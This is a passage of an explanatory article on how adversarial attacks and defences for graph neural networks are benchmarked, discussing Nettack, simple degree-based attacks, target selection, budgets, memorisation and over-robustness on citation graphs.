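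For each of the five smaller graphs, the benchmark uses five random splits, trains every network three times per split and attacks 50 correctly classified targets each time. A typical score therefore summarises 750 attacks. Of the 50 targets, ten have the highest degree, ten the lowest degree, ten the highest margin and ten the lowest margin, and the last ten are random. The attacker may make one to five edits, whatever the target's degree. The benchmark reports only misclassification rates, so it doesn't show how the attacks change the average margin.

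The paper's pseudocode defines the "success rate" as the share of targets still classified correctly, which is the attack's failure rate. The text and tables instead use the percentage of targets misclassified. Only this second definition fits the numbers, because they generally rise with the number of edits, whereas the share classified correctly would fall. One table that compares the defences also has the label "higher is better" and prints the highest misclassification rates in bold, although these are the worst results for a defence.

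### Nettack leads on one type of graph

On the homophilous graphs, Nettack had the best average rank against undefended networks, 1.64 out of seven. FGA, a simple gradient attack, came second with 3.10. But in evasion tests with a single edit, PR-BCD was the strongest attack in four of the 12 combinations of graph and network, more than any other attack. On CiteSeer, for example, PR-BCD fooled the GCN on 34.5% of the targets, compared with 28.1% for Nettack.

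Nettack was close to useless on the heterophilous graphs. The paper's text ranks it second worst, but in the tables it is the weakest of the seven attacks in 49 of 50 comparisons on undefended networks. Even with five edits, it fooled a fixed GCN on 2% of the Squirrel targets, while PR-BCD fooled it on 73%. Testing this GCN with Nettack alone would give an attack failure rate of 0.98, even though the network has no defence.

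Ngo and colleagues don't explain this collapse. One possible reason is that Nettack tends to link targets to low-degree nodes, while on heterophilous graphs links between high-degree nodes can be damaging. An attack that simply links targets to high-degree nodes did well on both of these graphs, which fits this explanation.

Nettack has no score on OGB-ArXiv because it was too slow. Choosing one edit took about 21 minutes per target, compared with less than half a second on Cora. Only three attacks finished within the 120-hour limit. The strongest was SGA, which searches only a small part of the graph. It fooled a fixed GCN on 37% of the targets with one edit and 59% with five.

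### What the defences achieved

In evasion tests, defences reduced the average misclassification rate under Nettack from 49.1% to 32.2%, but the reduction varied widely between networks. The table shows the mean misclassification rate over the three homophilous graphs and all five budgets, calculated from the published results.

| Network | Misclassified under Nettack, evasion (%) |
|---|---|
| GCN, undefended | 51 |
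| RGCN | 51 |
| Jaccard-GCN | 45 |
| GRAND | 38 |
| GNNGuard | 13 |

RGCN was no better than the undefended GCN, and Jaccard-GCN was only slightly better.

The paper's poisoning average for defended networks, 23.6%, is probably wrong. In the detailed tables, Nettack generally does at least as well against defended networks after retraining as before it. Nettack's mean rises from 45% to 48% against Jaccard-GCN and from 13% to 15% against GNNGuard. The benchmark is therefore no evidence that retraining helps the Jaccard filter, which makes retraining a less likely explanation for the filter's much better score in its designers' own poisoning tests.

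The benchmark omits attacks tailored to each defence, so it shows GNNGuard in first place only against attackers who don't design their edits around it. Ngo and colleagues ran direct PR-BCD attacks only on RGCN and ElasticGNN, a defence that tolerates large differences along a few edges, so their results don't show how GNNGuard would perform against such attacks.

A comparison with RUNG suggests how much this omission matters. With five edits per target on Cora, GNNGuard misclassified 25% of Nettack's targets and RUNG 43%. In the adaptive tests by Hou and colleagues, GNNGuard did worse than RUNG, classifying 2% of its targets correctly at the largest budget, compared with 69% for RUNG. The two experiments used different versions of Cora and different targets, but these differences are unlikely to explain such a large reversal.

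### A simple attack that beats the optimised ones

The benchmark includes a deliberately simple attack, L¹D-RND, which uses only degrees and features. It has no surrogate, computes no gradients and doesn't look at the classes. For each edit it effectively tosses a coin:

- To add an edge, it draws a random sample of nodes that aren't neighbours of the target and links the target to the one with the highest degree.
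- To delete an edge, it draws a random sample of the target's original neighbours and removes the link to the one with the largest total of feature values, counting that neighbour's own neighbours too.

This attack took 0.17 seconds in total to choose one edit for each of 50 Cora targets, while Nettack took 19.7 seconds. It was the weakest of the seven attacks on undefended homophilous graphs, but on defended networks it had the highest misclassification rate in 19 of 45 evasion settings and 18 of 45 poisoning settings. These counts cover only three of the nine defences. It came last against Jaccard-GCN and ElasticGNN.

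Its best results were against GRAND, where it won in 26 of 30 settings. The table shows the percentage of Cora targets misclassified after two edits in an evasion test.

| Network | Nettack | L¹D-RND |
|---|---|---|
| GCN, undefended | 49.6 | 22.5 |
| GRAND | 30.0 | 63.5 |

GRAND is clearly more robust than the GCN against Nettack, but much less robust against the simple attack. An attacker needs no knowledge of GRAND to exploit this weakness, so relying on Nettack's failure rate is a problem even when attackers are poorly informed.

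Ngo and colleagues suggest that many defences are designed for the kind of edits an optimised attack makes, and that links to high-degree nodes don't fit this pattern. When they split the attack into its two parts, adding links alone often matched or beat the full attack.

The number of averaging steps may also matter. In a two-layer GCN, a new neighbour with many edges gets little weight. But if a network repeats the same averaging many times, a node's weight becomes proportional to √(d + 1), where d is its number of edges, so nodes with many edges count most. In some of the benchmark's settings, GRAND averages over more steps than a two-layer GCN (up to eight steps), which could make links to such nodes more harmful. The benchmark doesn't test this explanation.

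### Which nodes are the targets?

In the benchmark's poisoning tests, undefended networks misclassified high-degree targets at average rates of only 0.05 to 0.28 under the seven attacks. The next table gives the misclassification rate by degree in evasion tests, averaged over four undefended networks and three strong attacks (Nettack, FGA and PR-BCD).

| Target's degree | 1 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 14 |
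|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, misclassified (%) | 88 | 79 | 61 | 50 | 31 | 6 |
| CiteSeer, misclassified (%) | 84 | 71 | 47 | 26 | 35 | 0 |

The decline isn't perfectly smooth. On Cora, for instance, the rate rises back to 47% at degree 12, but with a standard deviation of 41 points. The overall trend is clear, and feature edits also show it, succeeding on 95% of low-degree targets and 12% of high-degree ones.

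An experimenter can therefore get almost any score by choosing the targets. Ngo and colleagues argue that the usual sample of 40, with its few high-degree nodes, overstates both the power of the attacks and the weakness of the networks. When they selected targets without using degree, the misclassification rate rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points. The effect was largest on PubMed, where Nettack with one edit fooled a fixed GCN on 33.7% of the targets chosen partly by degree and 57.7% of those chosen without regard to degree.

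Their own sample has the opposite bias for estimating how vulnerable a typical node is. The ten highest-degree nodes make up a fifth of the targets but less than 0.4% of the nodes in Cora. Ngo and colleagues defend the choice by pointing out that many real networks have far higher average degrees than these citation graphs. That is a good reason to include high-degree nodes, but it doesn't justify making them a fifth of the targets. Reporting a separate score for each group would let readers weight the groups to match the graph they care about. The randomly chosen targets are the relevant group for estimating the average risk on the test graph itself.

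### Tuned and untuned networks

Before deploying a network, an operator normally tries many settings, such as the number of layers and the learning rate, and keeps the ones that give the highest accuracy on validation nodes. Many attack studies skip this step and use fixed settings from earlier work. Ngo and colleagues tuned every network on the clean graph, separately for each split, and compared the results with those for fixed settings.

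Tuning selects for accuracy on clean data, and it can make a network considerably easier to attack. In a poisoning test on Cora, SGA with five edits fooled GIN, one of the undefended networks, on 69% of the targets with tuning and 49% without it. Tuning can also make a network harder to attack. On PubMed, Nettack with four edits fooled a fixed GraphSAGE network on 43% of the targets with tuning, compared with 59% without it.

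The average change was 5.2 percentage points, up or down. For Nettack against a GCN on Cora, it was never more than about three points, so the problem has fairly little effect on the most common test in this literature. It has more effect on comparisons between different architectures. If designers tune their own defence but copy old settings for its competitors, a five-point gain may come from the tuning alone.

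The benchmark also tunes some networks more thoroughly than others. It tried 4,374 combinations of settings for GRAND and 2,187 for the GCN, but 48 for GNNGuard and six for Jaccard-GCN. GNNGuard won despite the short search, but Jaccard-GCN might have scored somewhat better with a longer one.

### One budget is one point on a curve

A misclassification rate at a single budget can't show how quickly a defence fails as the attacker makes more edits. The table gives the percentage of Cora targets misclassified under Nettack in the benchmark's evasion tests.

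| Edits per target | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, undefended | 29.6 | 49.6 | 56.8 | 62.1 | 63.7 |
| GRAND | 12.7 | 30.0 | 39.9 | 48.1 | 51.7 |
| RUNG | 19.2 | 28.4 | 34.1 | 40.1 | 42.7 |
| GNNGuard | 6.8 | 13.1 | 16.9 | 20.4 | 25.1 |

GRAND looks 6.5 points better than RUNG with one edit but nine points worse with five. Both gaps are more than three times their standard error if the 15 runs are independent, so the reversal is probably real. A paper that reported only one of these budgets could rank either defence higher, depending on the budget.

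#### Fixed or relative to degree?

The benchmark gives every target the same budget, whereas the 2018 rule (degree plus two) and the adaptive tests scale the budget with the target's degree. For a paper with 50 citations, five edits are 10% of its degree, while the 2018 rule would allow 52. High-degree nodes therefore look safe in the benchmark but not in the 2018 experiments.

A fixed budget fits better if every fake link costs the attacker about the same, for example when a fraudster has to pay for each account. A relative budget fits better if a defender would notice a large proportional change in a node's links.

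#### How many edits does the attacker need?

A third approach is to measure the required budget, the number of edits an attack needs to succeed. *Complex network effects on the robustness of graph convolutional networks* (Miller and colleagues, 2024) plots it against the attacker's chance of success, averaged over 25 random targets. A higher curve is better for the defender. The plot also shows how many fewer edits an attacker needs when accepting a lower chance of success.

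The required budget is closely related to the failure rate. Let F(b) be the failure rate with b edits, and suppose that a target misclassified at one budget is also misclassified at every larger one. Then

average required budget = F(0) + F(1) + F(2) + …

Suppose an attack needs 1, 2, 2, 4 and 11 edits to change a network's predictions for five targets. Its failure rate is 1 with no edits, 0.8 with one, 0.4 with two or three, and 0.2 with four to ten. Summed over every budget from zero to ten, these rates equal 4, the average number of edits needed. A test with a budget of two would measure only the 0.4, so it couldn't distinguish this network from one whose two remaining targets would both be misclassified after a third edit.

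The same sum gives a rough comparison of the Cora results above, if every target that survives five edits counts as needing six. The average is then 3.4 edits for the GCN, 4.2 for GRAND, 4.4 for RUNG and 5.2 for GNNGuard. These are lower bounds, and GNNGuard's is the least informative because three quarters of its targets survive the largest budget tested. An average can also depend heavily on a few very resistant targets, so the full curve is more useful.

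Measuring the required budget can reveal improvements that don't come from a new architecture. *Topological Effects on Attacks Against Vertex Classification* (2020) kept the same classifier but chose which nodes to label for training by their connections to the test nodes. In poisoning tests, this often at least doubled the number of edits Nettack needed. Miller and colleagues later tested one such selection method, GreedyCover, against influencer attacks on four graphs. It did at least as well as random selection, and often much better, on all but PubMed.

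In some of the 2020 tests, choosing different training nodes made the network much less confident in its wrong predictions without raising the required budget. In such a case, the average margin would improve but the failure rate would stay the same.

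## Is a failed attack always a good sign?

A failed attack is not always a good sign, because an attack also fails if the network doesn't use the edges or has memorised the graph as it was before the attack. The edits may also have changed which class the target most plausibly belongs to, and the unchanged prediction is then wrong. The failure rate counts all of these cases as successes for the defence.

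### Networks that ignore the graph

An MLP ignores the edges, so the failure rate of any attack on it in an evasion test equals its clean accuracy on the targets, whatever the budget. If the experimenter selects only targets that the MLP classifies correctly, the failure rate is 1.

A defended GNN can end up in the same position. In the 2026 benchmark, Ngo and colleagues found that GNNGuard deleted every edge of Chameleon, one of the two heterophilous graphs. Apparently, no linked nodes in this graph had features similar enough for GNNGuard to keep their edges. Its misclassification rate was 0.00, the best possible score, under all seven attacks and at all five budgets, with or without retraining. When a node has no neighbours left, GNNGuard's formula gives the node's own vector a weight of 1, so the network works like an MLP. Ngo and colleagues describe this as a weakness of GNNGuard despite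 the perfect score.

The results on Squirrel, the other heterophilous graph, look similar. Nettack's misclassification rate against GNNGuard was 18.8% whether it made one edit or five, and the rates for five of the other six attacks also stayed the same at every budget. The edits therefore probably didn't cause these errors. RUNG never misclassified more than 6% of the targets in evasion tests on these two graphs, but it is harder to judge because the scores alone can't show whether it uses the edges well or hardly uses them.

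For this reason, every table of results should include a features-only baseline, such as an MLP, with its accuracy before and after the attack. A defended network is worth using only if it beats this baseline on the clean graph and doesn't lose the advantage under attack. If c is the network's clean accuracy, F its accuracy on attacked nodes and m the accuracy of the MLP, the two are equally accurate overall when the share of nodes under attack is

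q = (c − m) / (c − F)

The next table applies this to the adaptive attacks by Hou and colleagues on Cora-ML, with as many edits as the target has edges. The MLP's accuracy there was 72.6%.

| Network | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) | Break-even share of attacked nodes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 82.7 | 2.7 | 13 |
| GNNGuard | 82.7 | 14.0 | 15 |
| Soft Median | 80.0 | 46.7 | 22 |
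| RUNG | 84.0 | 70.7 | 86 |

An operator who expects attacks on more than about 15% of the nodes would therefore do better with an MLP than with GNNGuard. The calculation assumes that attacked nodes are otherwise typical and that an attack on one node doesn't affect the others. RUNG's figure is very uncertain because a few points of sampling error in its accuracy under attack would change the figure a lot.

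Training can also push a network towards ignoring the graph. In their 2023 paper on adversarial training, Gosch and colleagues trained networks on graphs that an attack edited afresh at each training step. One of these networks, GPRGNN, first uses an MLP to compute scores H from each node's features, and then combines the scores of nodes up to ten steps away:

Z = softmax( γ₀H + γ₁ÂH + γ₂Â²H + … + γ₁₀Â¹⁰H )

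Training a GPRGNN sets the weights γ as well as the MLP's parameters. If every weight except γ₀ is zero, the model is an MLP. On a small social network, training against an attack with no limit on the edits at any one node produced a GPRGNN that made almost no use of the edges. Gosch and colleagues call this model very robust but not very useful. When they also capped the number of edits per node, training produced a GPRGNN that was robust and still used the graph.

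### Networks that memorise the clean graph

A network can also keep the accuracy that the clean graph provides without using the edited graph. In a transductive test, it can do this by memorising the clean graph, in the simplest case by storing a copy.

Gosch and colleagues prove that this trick is an optimal solution to the transductive problem. An attacker can always leave the graph alone, so a network's error under attack can't be lower than its error on the clean graph. With the stored graph, the two errors are equal. If the underlying network has the lowest possible clean error, no other network can have a lower error under attack. A network can therefore get the best possible score in such a test without being able to cope with harmful edges.

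GPRGNN came close to this on Cora by memorising guessed labels for the test nodes, without storing an explicit copy of the graph. During its training, an attack could change as many edges as the graph contains. After training, the network classified 82.0% of the test nodes correctly on the clean graph and 81.7% after a PGD attack with the same budget. The strongest of the four attacks tested lowered accuracy only to 80.6%.

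The guessed labels came from a network that had used the clean graph, so they carried information about that graph into training. Comparing against an ordinary features-only baseline wouldn't reveal this problem, because an MLP trained only on the true labels is much less accurate on Cora. An MLP trained on the same guessed labels would be a fairer comparison. A GCN trained the same way as GPRGNN lost accuracy rapidly under attack, so a network also has to be flexible enough to memorise in this way.

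To prevent memorisation, Gosch and colleagues use an inductive test:

1. Remove the validation and test nodes, with all their edges, from the graph.
2. Train the network on what remains, with 20 labelled nodes per class.
3. Add the test nodes, which make up a tenth of the graph, and their edges.
4. Attack the enlarged graph and measure accuracy on the test nodes.

A stored copy of the training graph doesn't help here, because it doesn't contain the nodes that the network has to classify. Guessed labels can't leak information about those nodes either.

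In the inductive test on Cora, PR-BCD with a 25% budget lowered the accuracy of an adversarially trained GPRGNN from 79.9% to 66.3%. In the transductive test, the same attack with the same nominal budget lowered it only from 82.0% to 81.6%. The two networks were trained against attacks of different strengths, but the comparison suggests much of the apparent robustness in the transductive test came from memorisation. Some of the robustness was real, because an ordinary GCN fell to 44.1% in the inductive test.

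These were global attacks, but the argument applies equally to Nettack. The evasion tests by Ngo and colleagues are transductive, so their scores can't rule out memorisation. The defended networks may not have memorised the graph, and the undefended GCN clearly didn't, since Nettack fooled it so often. Poisoning tests don't have this problem, because the retrained network never receives the clean graph.

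### Edits that change the right answer

An attack is supposed to leave the right answer unchanged, but Nettack's usual budget of the target's degree plus two makes this doubtful. For a paper with two citations, that allows four changes, enough to remove both citations and add two to papers on another topic. All its neighbours are then on the new topic, and a network that still predicts the old one may be wrong.

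Measuring how often this happens requires knowing the right answer for the edited graph. In *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023) therefore generated synthetic graphs from rules they chose. Each graph has 1,000 nodes in two classes. A node's 21 features vary randomly around the centre of its class, and the two centres are K standard deviations apart, so a larger K makes the features more informative. Two nodes share an edge with a probability of 0.63% if they belong to the same class and 0.15% otherwise. With these probabilities, a node has about as many same-class and different-class neighbours as a node in Cora.

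Because the rules are known, probability theory gives the best possible classifier for a new node, which always picks the most likely class. If the classes are equally large, it comes down to adding up evidence:

evidence for class A = K · t + 1.44 · (neighbours in A − neighbours in B)

Here t is the node's position on the line between the two centres, measured from the midpoint towards the centre of A. The factor 1.44 is roughly the logarithm of 0.63/0.15. The classifier picks A if the total is positive and B if it is negative.

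Suppose K is 1.5 and a node with typical class-A features (t = 0.75) has three neighbours in A and one in B. The evidence for A is 1.13 + 2.88 = 4.01. Three new links to nodes in B lower it to −0.31, which makes B the more likely class. Because the node has four edges, Nettack's usual budget would allow six edits, twice the number needed to change the right answer.

The table shows how often Nettack's own edits had this effect, along with the accuracy of the best classifier on the clean graph.

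| K | Best accuracy from features alone (%) | Best accuracy with the graph (%) | Class changed by one edit (%) | Class changed by degree plus two edits (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59.0 | 90.3 | 9.7 | 73.7 |
| 1.0 | 68.4 | 91.7 | 9.1 | 90.1 |
| 1.5 | 76.5 | 93.1 | 6.8 | 89.8 |
| 2.0 | 83.4 | 94.7 | 4.4 | 79.6 |
| 3.0 | 92.6 | 97.4 | 1.9 | 50.2 |
| 5.0 | 99.3 | 99.8 | 0.2 | 8.6 |

The usual budget of edits changed the most likely class for most nodes wherever the graph added much information to the features. A single edit rarely changed it, so this objection applies much less to results for small budgets.

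At K = 1.5, the best possible classifier for these graphs would change its prediction for about 90% of the nodes, so its failure rate would be only about 0.1. An MLP would keep all its predictions, so its failure rate would equal its clean accuracy, 0.74. An MLP would therefore rank far above the best possible classifier on failure rate.

#### Over-robustness

Gosch and colleagues call a network over-robust at a node if it agrees with the best classifier before the attack, and some permitted set of edits then changes the best classifier's prediction but not the network's. In a true adversarial example, the edits change the network's prediction but not the best classifier's.

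Over-robustness is the share of the edits a network withstands that don't count as useful robustness, because the node's most likely class has changed. Suppose a network keeps its prediction for a node through four edits, but the most likely class changes at the third. Only the first two edits count as useful robustness, so the over-robustness is 50%. For a whole graph, the share is calculated after dividing the number of edits by each node's degree and averaging over the nodes.

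The results below use budgets equal to the target's degree. The weak attack links the target to the nodes of the other class whose features are most similar to the target's. For the best classifier, links to all nodes of the other class are equally harmful, so this attack changes the right answer as quickly as a strong one. It has less effect on a GNN, which also averages the features of the new neighbours.

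| Over-robustness (%) | K = 0.5 | K = 1.0 | K = 1.5 | K = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, weak attack | 30.3 | 25.7 | 19.8 | 14.1 |
| GCN, Nettack | 11.4 | 6.0 | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| GraphSAGE, Nettack | 17.7 | 15.7 | 12.3 | 9.9 |
| MLP, Nettack | 26.4 | 28.4 | 25.0 | 19.2 |

Nettack usually fools the GCN before the edits change the right answer, so little of the GCN's measured robustness is over-robustness, and Nettack's successes against undefended GCNs are mostly real errors by the network. But the more edits a network withstands, the more of them can come after the right answer has changed. The MLP is the extreme case, with about a quarter of its measured robustness beyond that point for K up to 1.5. The experiment didn't include networks designed as defences, and Gosch and colleagues ask what kind of robustness such defences improve.

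They also found that correcting for over-robustness changes the ranking of networks little under strong attacks but can change it a lot under weak ones. Under random links to the other class, label propagation, which spreads the known labels along the edges, looked like the least robust method before the correction but was the most robust for K up to 0.5 after it. This is another reason to use adaptive attacks on defended networks, since an attack that works well on a GCN may be weak against a defence.

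Adding label propagation to a GCN reduced its over-robustness under Nettack at K = 0.5 from 11.4% to 3.6%, so it withstood fewer of the edits that change the right answer. Its clean accuracy also rose from 71.5% to 86.1%, because label propagation adds the neighbours' known labels to the features a GCN already uses.

#### Why the degree test doesn't help

Nettack's degree test can't detect a change in the correct label. Gosch and colleagues illustrate this with a swap that replaces an edge i–j inside class A and an edge u–v inside class B with the edges i–v and u–j. Every node keeps its degree, so the test statistic stays at zero, but both new edges join different classes. Repeating the swap can turn a homophilous graph into a heterophilous one.

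They also ran Nettack with and without the test on synthetic graphs whose degrees follow a power law, and measured almost the same over-robustness in both cases.

#### Real graphs

Nobody knows the best classifier for a real citation graph, so the evidence from such graphs is indirect. In an inductive test on Cora-ML, Gosch and colleagues linked papers to similar ones from one other class until a GCN changed its prediction. Papers with only one citation needed a median of more than ten new links. Gosch and colleagues suspect that the most resistant predictions are over-robust, but the test can't prove it. Many of the same GCN's other predictions change after a few well-chosen edits, so a single network can be both over-robust and vulnerable.

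### When the true class is fixed

A defender can object that in many applications the true class doesn't depend on the edges. An account that sends spam is still a spam account after its owner links it to a hundred honest users. A paper on neural networks doesn't become a theory paper because someone adds six false citations. In such cases the defender wants the prediction to stay the same however many edges the attacker adds, and it would be wrong to call a network that achieves this "over-robust".

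The objection is sound. The best classifier in the synthetic experiment treats every link as coming from the rules that generated the graph. If an attacker may have added some of the links, links are weaker evidence, and a classifier should rely on them less.

But relying less on links can make the network misclassify papers whose links are real. A neural-networks paper with several false links may look exactly like a real theory paper that uses some neural-network vocabulary. The network has only the graph it receives, so it would give both papers the same prediction and be wrong about at least one. How much weight the links deserve depends on how common attacks are and which mistake does more harm.

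Gosch and colleagues prove that, for a newly added node, a classifier can have both the best possible accuracy and the best possible robustness. Their proof defines the right answer as the most likely class on the edited graph. If the true class instead stays fixed when the graph is edited, accuracy and robustness can conflict again, as with the two indistinguishable papers.

In other applications, the node's true class does change. Gosch and colleagues give the example of an attacker who takes over an honest user's social-media account and tries to stay undetected. The account's old features may still look harmless while its new links point to malicious activity. A graph neural network that still classifies the account as honest has missed the attack, but its prediction would count as correct in a test that kept the original label.
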